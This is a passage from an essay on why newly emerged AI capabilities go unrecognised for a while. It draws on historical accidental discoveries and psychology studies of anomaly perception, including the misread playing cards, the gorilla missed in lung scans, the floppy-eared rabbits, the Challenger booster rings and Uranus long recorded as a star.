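The third argument draws on the history of technology and doesn't require any prediction. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, observed that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and failed permanently after three weeks. The first aeroplane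 to fly across the ocean crash-landed in Ireland. If AI follows the same pattern, a new ability will first appear in a form that hardly anyone could use, for good or ill, and it will matter little if the ability goes unnoticed for a few months.

Korzekwa gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns was mostly wrong. His examples came mainly from a project that looked for sudden leaps in technology, so they may not represent inventions in general. He also left out records for large ships and tall buildings, because these often depended on someone having the money and the desire to build big. A critic could argue that larger language models should be left out for the same reason.

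Korzekwa calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception, because the first one worked as a weapon. He attributes this to wartime urgency, secrecy and scarce materials, which forced the engineers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. The laser counts against a rival explanation, that nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that even a crude bomb was bound to be devastating. Lasers also had an enormous physical advantage over older lights, but the first one didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. A poor laser was cheap to build and improve, so nobody needed the first one to be useful. Large AI models look more like the bomb in this respect, because each costs a great deal and its makers want a product at the end. Korzekwa allowed that a multibillion-dollar effort by a state might produce a first version that was already dangerous.

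His reason for expecting poor first versions also doesn't apply well to unplanned capabilities. Inventors reach a milestone by sacrificing other things, as when engineers give up a bomber's ability to carry bombs so that it can cross an ocean. Nobody makes such trade-offs for an ability they don't know about, so it starts out as strong as training happens to make it. GPT-3, for example, was already good at three-digit addition when OpenAI first offered the model to customers.

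The biggest difficulty is that inventions improve very quickly after the first version, which is another of Korzekwa's patterns. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the laser's invention. A poor first version therefore gives people more time only if somebody notices it before it improves. The players did notice written-out reasoning while it was still poor, which supports the optimists. But by the time the research field accepted the ability in 2022, a later version of GPT-3 was already good at it.

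## The case that the delay lies in the observers

People who hold the third view think the 18-month gap between the game players and the research field was typical. They attribute such gaps to what people expect to see and what they do when they see something else. Since the 1940s, sociologists and psychologists have studied how people see anomalies, which are observations that don't fit their expectations, and set them aside.

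The argument that observers cause the delay mostly concerns what happens after an ability has appeared in a model's output. While Park and colleagues' image generator was still drawing something else, nobody could have noticed that it could draw small blue circles. But observers also matter earlier, because they choose the prompts, and few people ask a model for something they think it can't do.

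### What the observer contributes

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754 after a fairy tale whose heroes made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity" (McCay-Peet and Wells, 2017, *Serendipity in the Sciences*). The sociologist Robert Merton defined it more exactly in 1948. In his account, a serendipitous finding is unanticipated, because the researcher was looking into something else. It is also anomalous and "strategic", meaning that it bears on a more general idea and so is worth pursuing. Merton thought that whether a finding was strategic depended more on what the observer brought to it than on the finding itself.

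Merton's own example came from a housing development that he called Craftown. Parents there told interviewers that they went out more in the evenings because there were more teenagers around to mind the children. But Craftown had fewer teenagers per child than the places the parents had moved from. An interviewer could easily have dismissed this as a mistake about numbers. Merton concluded that the parents knew and trusted more of the local teenagers, so more of them seemed to be available.

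A century earlier, the historian of science William Whewell objected to crediting discoveries to luck, writing that "such accidents never happen to common men". The players who got a cartoon wolf to do arithmetic are a fair counterexample, because they were ordinary people who made a discovery by accident.

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), explained why trained people can be slow to see an anomaly. Scientists work mostly on problems within a shared framework that shapes what results they expect, and they tend to fit what they see into it. For example, several astronomers recorded Uranus as a star before anyone recognized it as a planet. But Kuhn also argued that precise expectations help people notice anomalies, because only someone who knows exactly what should happen can tell that something has gone wrong.

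This second point is a problem for AI because no theory predicts which sums a language model should get wrong, in the way that an astronomer can calculate where a planet should be tonight. A new ability may therefore not contradict any firm belief, and people may take it for one more odd thing the model did.

### The floppy-eared rabbits

In 1958 the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox published a study of two medical researchers in New York, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner. Both had injected rabbits with papain, a protein-digesting enzyme from papaya, and seen the rabbits' ears flop. Thomas eventually explained the effect, but Kellner didn't. Barber and Fox called Thomas's case "serendipity gained" and Kellner's "serendipity lost".

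Thomas was studying rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart and joints. He suspected that protein-cutting enzymes from bacteria caused the damage, so he tried other protein-cutting enzymes on rabbits (Bashyam, 2007, *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears*). None produced the damage he was looking for, but one, papain, made the rabbits' ears droop within hours. The ears stood up again after three or four days.

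Barber and Fox report that Thomas tried hard to find out why. He looked at slices of the ears under a microscope and saw nothing wrong. Like most pathologists, he thought of cartilage as an inert and rather dull tissue, so he didn't suspect it. He had used up his budget for rabbits and was busy with another project, so he let the matter drop.

Several years later, while using the ears as a demonstration for medical students, he put slices from treated ears next to slices from normal ones. The treated ears had lost much of their matrix, the firm material between the cartilage cells. The loss was easy to see beside a normal ear, but he had missed it when he looked at treated ears alone.

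Kellner was studying damage to heart muscle. He told Barber and Fox that he had been thinking about muscle and it hadn't occurred to him that the cartilage might have changed. His laboratory nevertheless used the ears to test batches of papain, since floppy ears meant that the batch was potent.

Kellner and Thomas started with the same wrong idea about cartilage, but Thomas got a second chance to look, with fresh rabbits and students who needed to see what a normal ear looked like. He had also kept discussing the puzzle with his colleagues. Barber and Fox thought it typical of science that the solution came "through informal exchanges between scientists" instead of published papers. The papain itself mattered too. In his 1956 paper, *Reversible Collapse of Rabbit Ears After Intravenous Papain*, Thomas reported that two purified components of papain did not make the ears collapse, so a laboratory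 with a purer supply might never have seen a floppy ear.

Such delays are hard to measure from published accounts, which can leave them out. In his paper, Thomas says only that he injected the rabbits "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion". In Bashyam's history, Thomas injects the rabbits, examines the ears and finds that the matrix is missing, with no gap of several years and no mention of Kellner. A reader of either account would think Thomas explained the ears almost as soon as he saw them.

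The study compares only two people, whom Barber and Fox interviewed after the outcome was known. *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance* (Nguyen and Khuc, 2022) uses it to validate a new theory of serendipity, but two retrospective interviews are weak evidence for that. Barber and Fox's study shows that two competent observers can see the same thing and respond differently, but not which of the differences between them mattered most.

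### Playing cards in the wrong colour

Psychologists can control those differences better. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students five playing cards each. Some were ordinary and others had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared for a hundredth of a second at first, then for increasingly long periods, up to one second. The students described what they saw each time, and Bruner and Postman counted a card as recognised after two correct descriptions in a row.

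The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise an ordinary card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at one second.

All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as a normal card, getting either its colour or its suit wrong. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students saw a red spade or club as a colour in between, such as purple, brown or "rusty black". Sixteen became confused at some point, including one who said "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!"

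The most useful result for the question of delay is that students recognised trick cards faster after seeing others. They needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card was the first card they saw, and seeing ordinary cards beforehand didn't help. After one trick card, they needed 230 milliseconds to recognise the next, and after two or three they needed only 84. If the same holds for AI, people will take longest to recognise the first ability of a new kind, and will recognise later ones faster because they know that such things happen.

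Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected, but their data can be read in other ways. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one for their paper, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The results were mixed, and Horner and Tung thought their findings didn't fit the idea of resistance.

The students may simply have been guessing sensibly. Suppose that one card in a thousand is a misprint, and that a brief glimpse gives the wrong colour 5% of the time. Someone who glimpses a red six of spades should then think there is only a 2% chance that the card is really red. After a second such glimpse the chance is 27%, and after a third it is 87%, provided that the errors are independent. On these figures, ignoring the first anomaly is the right thing to do, and ignoring the third is a mistake. (Calling a heart a spade 44 times is harder to excuse.)

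### The gorilla in the scan

People can also miss an anomaly entirely because they are busy with something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules (small abnormal growths) in lung scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

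Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a more realistic test than the one with the gorilla, using an abnormality that could matter to a patient. In this test, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, and 33 of them did not report it.

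They also describe a study of 60 patients with known brain lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading of the scans missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. The instructions raised the detection rate from 65% to about 93%. Radiologists told what to look for may also see lesions that aren't there, so the comparison slightly overstates their advantage.

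Hults and colleagues caution that these studies prove only so much, because many didn't check that the object was truly unexpected or didn't say what counted as noticing it. A missed breast mass, for example, could result from a habit of searching only inside the chest wall rather than from inattentional blindness. For a developer who has overlooked an ability, the exact mechanism matters less than the fact that something visible went unreported.

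The evidence is mixed on whether more expert observers would do better. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They don't consider this a flaw, because ignoring what doesn't matter is part of being good at the job. Tests of general mental ability don't predict who will notice an unexpected object. Hults and colleagues therefore suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or a different task.

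In 2020, OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to the radiologists. They wanted to know whether GPT-3 gave the right answer to a sum, so a long conversation between two characters would have got in the way, though the players wanted one.

The gorilla studies also give some support to people who expect short delays. In the largest, an online survey, 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees (about 5%) reported the gorilla. If each person's chance of seeing it is independent, a group of 60 has a 95% chance of including someone who does, and a popular AI model has far more than 60 users. But others then have to believe that person, when nearly everyone else in the group will say there was nothing there.

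### How laboratories treat surprises

The easiest way to study what scientists do with an anomaly is to watch them at the time. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and taped the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results.

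More than half of the results, 223, went against what the scientists had predicted. In 196 of those cases, or 88%, they first blamed the method, for example by suspecting that they had kept the samples at the wrong temperature. They considered changing their theory in only 27 cases.

The scientists then followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of these came out the same way again. They now offered theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 and blamed the method for the other 33. One repetition had raised the share of theoretical explanations from 12% to 61%.

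The scientists' first reaction looks fairly sensible, since 70 of the 154 results they checked did not recur. The weakness is that nobody followed up the other 69 surprises. If those would have recurred as often as the checked results, about 38 of them were repeatable. The true number is probably lower, because scientists are likely to repeat the results that look most promising.

The team then tried a simplified version on 32 volunteers, who read about a red pill that might make people happy and saw results from 40 patients, one at a time. With a plausible explanation of how the pill worked, strong evidence raised the volunteers' ratings on a five-point scale by 2.03 points more than weak evidence did. With an implausible explanation, the difference was only 1.27 points, so the volunteers were discounting evidence they didn't expect. By the fortieth patient, the gap between these two differences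 had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

Repetition is the most reliable way for a dismissed anomaly to become recognised, which is a problem for rare or fragile abilities. Someone who sees a language model do something remarkable, tries again and gets nonsense has good reason to blame chance. This is likely to happen because ordinary sampling is partly random. Researchers usually first attribute a surprising success to a flaw in the test, such as the model having memorised the answer or someone having picked the best of many attempts, and they are often right.

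### Warnings that organisations get used to

An organisation can fail to recognise an anomaly even when several of its members have seen it. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters and found that most of the disasters had what he called an incubation period, when events that didn't fit the accepted view of the dangers piled up without anyone acting on them.

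One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where in 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps above the village had slid before, and local people had complained about the danger. Turner found that organisations often dismissed such complaints because they assumed outsiders understood less than they did. In other cases, the information was scattered among different people, or a more obvious problem had taken everyone's attention.

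The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and decided that the joint still had a safety margin, so the shuttle kept flying. When later flights came back with damaged rings, each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In January 1986 a joint failed on a cold morning, and all seven of Challenger's crew died.

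Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them. She also found that the rules let a team redefine an anomaly as an acceptable risk one small step at a time. Kellner's laboratory did something similar, harmlessly, when it began using floppy ears as a test of papain.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They compared the temperatures of the earlier flights that had damaged rings and found no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, as did all four colder flights. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest would have been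 about 1 in 300. Like Thomas, the engineers had made the mistake of studying the damaged cases without comparing them with normal ones.

### Does it only look obvious now?

The main criticism of all this work is that signals look clearer once people know how things turned out, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked how likely that ending had been, given the facts in the account. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when that ending was false.

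The shuttle calculation is open to this objection because anyone who does it today knows to sort the flights by temperature. Vaughan herself stressed that the warnings were mixed and weak at the time, because there were undamaged flights between the damaged ones.

A related problem is that people collect the stories in which the doubters were wrong. In *Disbelief Greeted Classics In Top U.K. Medical Journals*, Dixon describes how Marina Seabright saw strange stripes on chromosomes in 1967 and senior specialists dismissed them as artefacts. He reports that four of the six most-cited papers from two leading journals recorded ideas that others had at first rejected or disbelieved. But nobody keeps a list of the strange results that really were artefacts, so these cases don't show how often the specialists were right.

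Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, offer two terms that suit the AI cases. A "premature" discovery is one that scientists overlook at the time, and a "postmature" discovery is one that seems, in hindsight, to have come later than it should have. The players' posts of July 2020 look premature. Under these definitions, both terms are judgments made in hindsight.

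The best reply to the criticism is that some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Bruner and Postman knew which cards were wrong before the students saw them, and Drew and colleagues put the gorilla in the scan themselves. Dunbar taped the biologists before anyone knew which surprises would hold up. These studies show that capable people overlook or explain away things in front of them, and that doing so is often reasonable.

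None of these cases provides a delay that can be applied to AI. The students were slow by a fraction of a second, and the radiologists had one short session. The delays in the rabbit and disaster cases lasted years, but those cases are the most exposed to hindsight. Observers' expectations can explain why one group recognises an ability long before another, but forecasting the delay in months requires dated records.

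The studies do suggest what to look for in those records. In the table below, the first three rows are based on experiments or taped meetings, and the rest mainly on case studies.

| Condition | Recognition is more likely when | Dismissal is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | the observer has met something similar, or knows exactly what should happen | error, chance or memorisation offers a ready explanation |
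| Attention | the observer has reason to look at the whole output | the task needs only one part of it |
| Repetition | the effect comes back when someone tries again | it appears once, or only now and then |
| Comparison | a normal case is available alongside the odd one | people examine only the odd cases |
| Time and materials | someone has the means and an occasion to look again | money has run out or another project is going well |
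| Colleagues | people with different expectations hear about it | the insiders have got used to it, or the report comes from an outsider |

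## How long famous accidental discoveries waited, and what ended the wait

The table below covers seven accidental discoveries for which surviving records show both when somebody first produced or recorded the effect and when somebody recognised it. These cases are famous partly because the delays make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how long a typical effect goes unrecognised.

| Effect | First produced or recorded | Recognised | Wait | What ended it |
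|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 23 December 1690, listed as a star | 13 March 1781 as something other than a star; as a planet some months later | 90 years | A better telescope and a second look |
| X-rays | 22 February 1890, accidental photograph | 8 November 1895 | 5 years 8 months | A fluorescent screen near a covered tube |
| Nuclear fission | May 1934 | December 1938 | 4 years 7 months | Chemical tests that found barium |
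| Cosmic microwave background | 1941, as an odd temperature | Early 1965 | 24 years | A phone call |
| Ozone hole | Late 1970s, as a fall in spring readings | 1984, published May 1985 | Roughly 5 to 7 years | A long record from one place |
| Superconductivity in magnesium diboride | About 1954 (compound made); 1957 (compound cooled far enough) | Announced 10 January 2001 | 47 or 44 years | Somebody tested it |
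| Penicillin | September 1928 | At once as a killer of bacteria; May 1940 as a treatment for infection | None, or 11 years 8 months | An experiment on eight mice |

### Seen but not followed up

Uranus is just bright enough to see without a telescope, and astronomers recorded it as a star at least 22 times between December 1690 and December 1771 (Forbes, *The Pre-Discovery Observations of Uranus*). John Flamsteed, Britain's first Astronomer Royal, made the earliest of these observations and listed the object as 34 Tauri. James Bradley, a later Astronomer Royal, saw it in 1748, 1750 and 1753, according to Royal Museums Greenwich (2020).

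The French astronomer Pierre Charles Le Monnier recorded Uranus about a dozen times without recognising it as a planet. A planet moves against the background of stars, so he could probably have discovered it by comparing his notes from different nights. Forbes explains that Le Monnier wanted a catalogue of stars to help him measure the Moon's position, which didn't require comparing one night with the next. His notes were also hard to use, because the figures were barely legible and the times were often several seconds out.

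William Herschel, a musician and amateur astronomer in Bath, came across Uranus on 13 March 1781 with a telescope he had built himself. It looked like a small disc instead of a point, and a few nights later it had moved. Herschel thought it was probably a comet. *Ammonia and Phosphine in the Clouds of Venus as Potentially Biological Anomalies* (2022), which uses Uranus as a historical example, points out that no theory ruled out another planet. Astronomers weren't expecting one. About six months later, Anders Lexell calculated the object's orbit and announced that it was a planet's.

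The X-ray case began with an evening of amateur photography at the University of Pennsylvania, which Goodspeed described in *Remarks made at the Demonstration of the Rontgen Ray*, a lecture he gave on 21 February 1896. Six years earlier, he and William Jennings, who photographed lightning, had been taking pictures of electric sparks. They had put coins and brass weights on some of their photographic plates. When they finished, Goodspeed got out some Crookes tubes to amuse his guest. These are glass tubes with almost all the air removed, which glow when a current passes through them.

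A few days later, Jennings reported that several covered plates had fogged and that one showed a disc. Neither man could explain it, and they forgot about it.

On 8 November 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen in Würzburg had covered a similar tube with black cardboard when he noticed that a nearby fluorescent screen was glowing. Light couldn't get through the cardboard, so something else had to be causing the glow. An Austrian newspaper broke the news on 5 January 1896, according to Nautilus. About five weeks later, Goodspeed asked Jennings to look through their old records, and Jennings found the plate with the disc. They concluded that the disc was the X-ray shadow of a coin.

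Later accounts have blurred some details. Penn Medicine says that Goodspeed recreated Röntgen's experiments in January 1896, but in his own lecture he dated his first clear success to 5 February. The picture of coins that LearningRadiology prints with the story is a duplicate from 1896, according to its caption. Goodspeed also grew more confident, calling the evidence "quite convincing" in the lecture and writing in *Science* three weeks later that the 1890 picture was "without a doubt" the first of its kind.

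Goodspeed's case was probably only the first that anyone could date. Julius Sachse, who spoke after him, said that physicists had produced the rays "thousands of times, in nearly every physical laboratory in the world". William Crookes had shown in 1879 what happened inside the kind of vacuum tube that produced them. If those tubes were already giving off X-rays then, the wait until their discovery in 1895 was at least 16 years.

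### Explained as something else

In the spring of 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Uranium, the heaviest element then known, became radioactive in several new ways. The group checked one of the products against the elements from lead (number 82) to uranium (number 92). It matched none of them, so they suggested they might have made element 93.

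In fact, some of the uranium nuclei had split into two much lighter ones, a process now called fission. The group didn't check for elements lighter than lead because every nuclear reaction known at the time turned an element into one only a place or two away in the periodic table.

The German chemist Ida Noddack objected in September 1934 that Fermi should have compared his product with all the known elements, and she suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Physicists ignored her. She had offered no mechanism and done no experiment, and her reputation had suffered from a claim to have found element 43, which nobody could confirm. Prejudice may well have played a part too, though popular accounts go too far in saying that she discovered fission and was ignored because she was a woman. Even so, testing her objection required only ordinary chemistry, so this is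 probably the clearest missed chance of the seven.

The Rome group missed a second chance when Edoardo Amaldi looked for particles coming out of bombarded uranium. He covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block its ordinary radiation, but the foil also blocked the fragments of split nuclei, which would have produced enormous signals in his detector.

Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin spent four years trying to identify the supposed new elements. Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, fled Germany in July 1938. That December, Hahn and Strassmann tried to separate what they thought was radium from barium, which they had added to carry it out of solution. They couldn't, because the product was itself barium, element 56. Hahn wrote to Meitner on 19 December, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the physics over Christmas. Fermi had received the Nobel Prize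 on 10 December, partly for producing new radioactive elements.

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. It now has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar measured its effect in 1941 without knowing what it was. He was studying starlight that had passed through cyanogen, a molecule made of one carbon and one nitrogen atom. In nearly empty space, almost all of these molecules should be in their lowest state of rotation, but some were in the next state up, which suggested that something was warming them. If n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of molecules in the two states, the temperature T in kelvin follows from

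n₁/n₀ = 3e^(−5.45/T)

About 28 molecules in the upper state for every 100 in the lower one gives McKellar's figure of 2.3 kelvin. (Some histories date the work to 1940, when he published an earlier paper on the same molecules.)

The astronomer Edward Wright, in *A Century of Cosmology*, quotes a 1950 textbook by Gerhard Herzberg, a future Nobel laureate, that said this temperature had "of course only a very restricted meaning". But Wright also shows that at least one person, Fred Hoyle, connected it with cosmology. Hoyle, who rejected the big bang theory, argued in 1950 that George Gamow's version of it would make space much hotter than McKellar had found. He overlooked an article by Gamow's colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who had estimated 1 or 5 kelvin. McKellar's figure fell between those two estimates, but nobody followed it up.

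Radio astronomers also came close in the 1950s. Émile Le Roux in France reported 3 ± 2 kelvin in 1955, which the review *The Cosmic Microwave Background* calls "almost certainly" a detection. According to *Cosmology* (2026), Tigran Shmaonov, a postgraduate at the Pulkovo Observatory in Russia, published a result of 4 ± 3 kelvin in a Soviet instruments journal in 1957. Calling these results detections is much easier now. If the margins are standard errors, random error alone would produce a reading as high as Le Roux's about 7% of the time, and one as high as Shmaonov's about 9% of the time.

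In 1961, E. A. Ohm of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey measured about 3 kelvin more noise from his antenna than he could explain, but the excess was within his margin of error. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a similar excess at the same laboratory in 1964. They published a figure of 3.5 ± 1.0 kelvin. Random error alone would produce an excess that large only about once in 4,300 tries.

Penzias and Wilson cleaned out the pigeon droppings that popular accounts emphasize, but the antenna's reading hardly changed. *An overview of Cosmology* reports that Penzias then phoned a friend, the astronomer Bernard Burke, about something else. Burke put him in touch with Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which was building a receiver to look for exactly this radiation. Dicke, who could explain the measurement, worked in the same state as Penzias and Wilson.

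### Marked as suspect

The British Antarctic Survey had measured the ozone above its Halley Bay station since the 1950s. In the 1960s, October readings averaged about 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead), but by 1984 they had fallen below 200. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the drop in *Nature* in May 1985. Their records showed the decline had begun in the late 1970s.

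NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since late 1978. Its software marked anything below 180 units as suspect, since nobody had reliably seen such values before, but it kept the readings. A popular version of the story wrongly says that NASA missed the hole because its computers threw them away. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a cluster of marked values over Antarctica from the previous October. They suspected the satellite because readings from the ground station at the South Pole seemed normal, but the ground readings turned out to be wrong. By the time the British paper appeared, the NASA team had decided that its low values were real and had submitted a paper to a conference that summer.

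The British team had been slow partly because its observers wrote their readings down by hand and a backlog had built up. In 1983 Shanklin prepared an open-day display, expecting it to show no change in ozone, but found that the spring values were low. Farman at first wondered whether his instrument was at fault, but a replacement gave low values too. It also seemed odd that NASA, with far more data, had reported nothing.

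A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station in September 1984. He had less than a year of measurements, compared with 27 years at Halley Bay, so he couldn't show that anything had changed.

Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. But they expected a gradual loss, mostly at high altitude, and nobody had predicted a large hole over Antarctica each spring.

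### Never put to the test

Magnesium diboride becomes a superconductor, meaning it conducts electricity without resistance, below about 39 kelvin, a remarkably high temperature for such a simple compound. *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride* (Bud'ko and Canfield, 2015) describes how chemists had known the compound for nearly half a century before anyone discovered this. In 1957, two researchers had even measured how much heat it absorbs at temperatures from about 18 to 305 kelvin. Their sample must have been superconducting at the lowest of these temperatures, but they reported nothing unusual. The change shows up only as a small step in such measurements, whereas a test of electrical resistance would have been hard to misread.

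*Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2010) blames the theory of the time. Researchers had tested many similar compounds of boron with metals such as niobium, but they thought the magnesium version was uninteresting because it lacked d-electrons, which they associated with good superconductors. *What Tc can teach about superconductivity* suggests that the compound was also hard to make, because magnesium and boron melt at very different temperatures. That explanation is less convincing, because the compound was a standard laboratory chemical. Bud'ko and Canfield also suspect that it didn't fit people's idea of a high-temperature superconductor, but they say this is conjecture.

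Jun Akimitsu's group announced the discovery at a conference in Sendai on 10 January 2001, so the decisive test must have taken place slightly before the date usually given. Something similar had happened with the copper oxides that set off a rush of superconductor research in 1986 and 1987. Bud'ko and Canfield note that chemists had made some of these materials almost a decade earlier but hadn't cooled them below 78 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They superconduct below about 40 kelvin.

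Of the seven cases, magnesium diboride most resembles an AI ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. More careful observers would have made little difference, because there was almost nothing to notice until somebody ran the right test.

Alexander Fleming, by contrast, noticed penicillin's effect at once. When he returned to St Mary's Hospital in London from his summer holiday in 1928, he found mould on a plate of bacteria, and the bacteria around it were dissolving. The mould more likely came from a laboratory downstairs, where a colleague was growing moulds, than through an open window, as the popular story has it. Fleming did see a possible medical use for penicillin, suggesting in his 1929 paper that it might serve as an antiseptic for infected tissue.

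The long wait was for proof that penicillin could cure an infection inside the body. Fleming injected mould juice into healthy animals to check that it was safe, but didn't try it on infected ones. He had some reason to doubt it would work, since it acted slowly, soon disappeared from the blood, and lost its strength when chemists tried to purify it. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, cured eye infections with the crude juice, but he never published the results.

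Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper in 1938 while surveying research on substances that kill bacteria. His colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract the penicillin. On 25 May 1940, Howard Florey, who led the group, infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the treated four were alive. It is debatable whether Fleming's much weaker mould juice would have saved a mouse in 1929, but testing it would have taken him only a night or two.

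### Five causes of delay

The psychological reasons for ignoring an anomaly apply to most of these cases, but the practical causes differ. Five recur: people lacked an instrument, ran no test, filtered out the data, believed a wrong theory, or didn't think the matter was their job.

A missing instrument is often a weak explanation for the wait, though it is the easiest one to give. One way to test it is to see whether people could detect the effect with their old equipment once they knew about it. Goodspeed mentions that Oliver Lodge, a physicist in Liverpool, had tried a related experiment about two years before the 1896 lecture and given up. After Röntgen's announcement, Lodge used the same tube and got pictures through wood and aluminium. In the decades after Herschel's discovery, astronomers found large asteroids with telescopes that had already been good enough to show them. The explanation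 is stronger for the radio measurements of the 1950s, which were too imprecise to be conclusive, and for penicillin, which nobody yet knew how to purify.

Filtering mattered less in the ozone case than people think, because NASA kept the readings. The foil in Rome is a better example of filtering because it removed the evidence before anyone could record it, so it couldn't be recovered later.

Wrong theories did the most damage when they led researchers to skip a test. This happened with fission and magnesium diboride, and in both cases the test was simple. The delay was much shorter for fission because several laboratories were working on uranium in the 1930s and kept getting results that didn't make sense. Hardly anyone was working on magnesium diboride, so nothing forced researchers to reconsider.

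Le Monnier's notes, the mysterious disc and McKellar's temperature went unexplained partly because explaining them was nobody's job. Each turned up in work on something else, and the people involved could finish that work without explaining what they had found. Penzias and Wilson weren't thinking about cosmology either, but they needed to account for a 3 kelvin discrepancy in their antenna's noise. Herzberg had no such need to explain McKellar's 2.3 kelvin.

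The longest waits were for Uranus and magnesium diboride, where nobody's work depended on the answer. The shortest was for fission, in one of the busiest fields in physics. Seven cases can only suggest a pattern, but if AI is similar, people should notice an ability sooner when it interferes with something they are trying to do.

*The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) describes a case that, unlike the other seven, shows the effect of secrecy. The astronomer Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses, in 1967. Around the same time, Charles Schisler, a US Air Force officer at a missile-warning radar in Alaska, independently found ten. He noticed that one signal came back every 23 hours and 56 minutes, which is how long the stars take to return to the same place in the sky. He went to a library and traced one signal to the Crab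 nebula. Recognition came quickly, but astronomers couldn't learn of it because the work stayed classified until after the military shut the radar down, about four decades later.

### Searching the old records

About five weeks after Röntgen's announcement, Goodspeed and Jennings found a picture that had puzzled them six years earlier. This is a look-back search, in which people check their old records after someone else announces an effect and find it already there.

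Similar searches followed several of the other discoveries. The German astronomer Johann Bode was searching old star catalogues within about six months of Herschel's discovery, and soon found that Tobias Mayer had recorded Uranus in 1756. In 1965, astronomers took less than seven months to show that the old cyanogen temperature matched the radiation Penzias and Wilson had found. NASA went back through its satellite data and published maps of the ozone hole in 1986. In each case, people needed weeks or months to find something they had overlooked for years, because they now knew what to look for. AI developers searched their own transcripts in this way in 2026.

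A quick first find doesn't mean the search is complete. Forbes describes how Johann Burckhardt found several more of Flamsteed's sightings by accident in 1816. He hadn't been looking for them because he assumed Bode had already found them. Alexis Bouvard then worked through Le Monnier's notebooks and brought the total there to twelve. Researchers added another Flamsteed sighting in the twentieth century.

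Bouvard couldn't fit these old sightings to the same orbit as the newer ones, and the mismatch helped persuade astronomers that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found that planet in Berlin on 23 September 1846, in one night, by comparing the sky with a new star chart (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). James Challis had been searching from Cambridge since July and had already recorded Neptune three times without recognising it.

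Galileo recorded Neptune in December 1612 and January 1613 while observing Jupiter's moons. Swerdlow writes in *A curiosity* that Galileo even noted that it seemed to have moved relative to a nearby star. Nobody realised he had seen Neptune until 1980.

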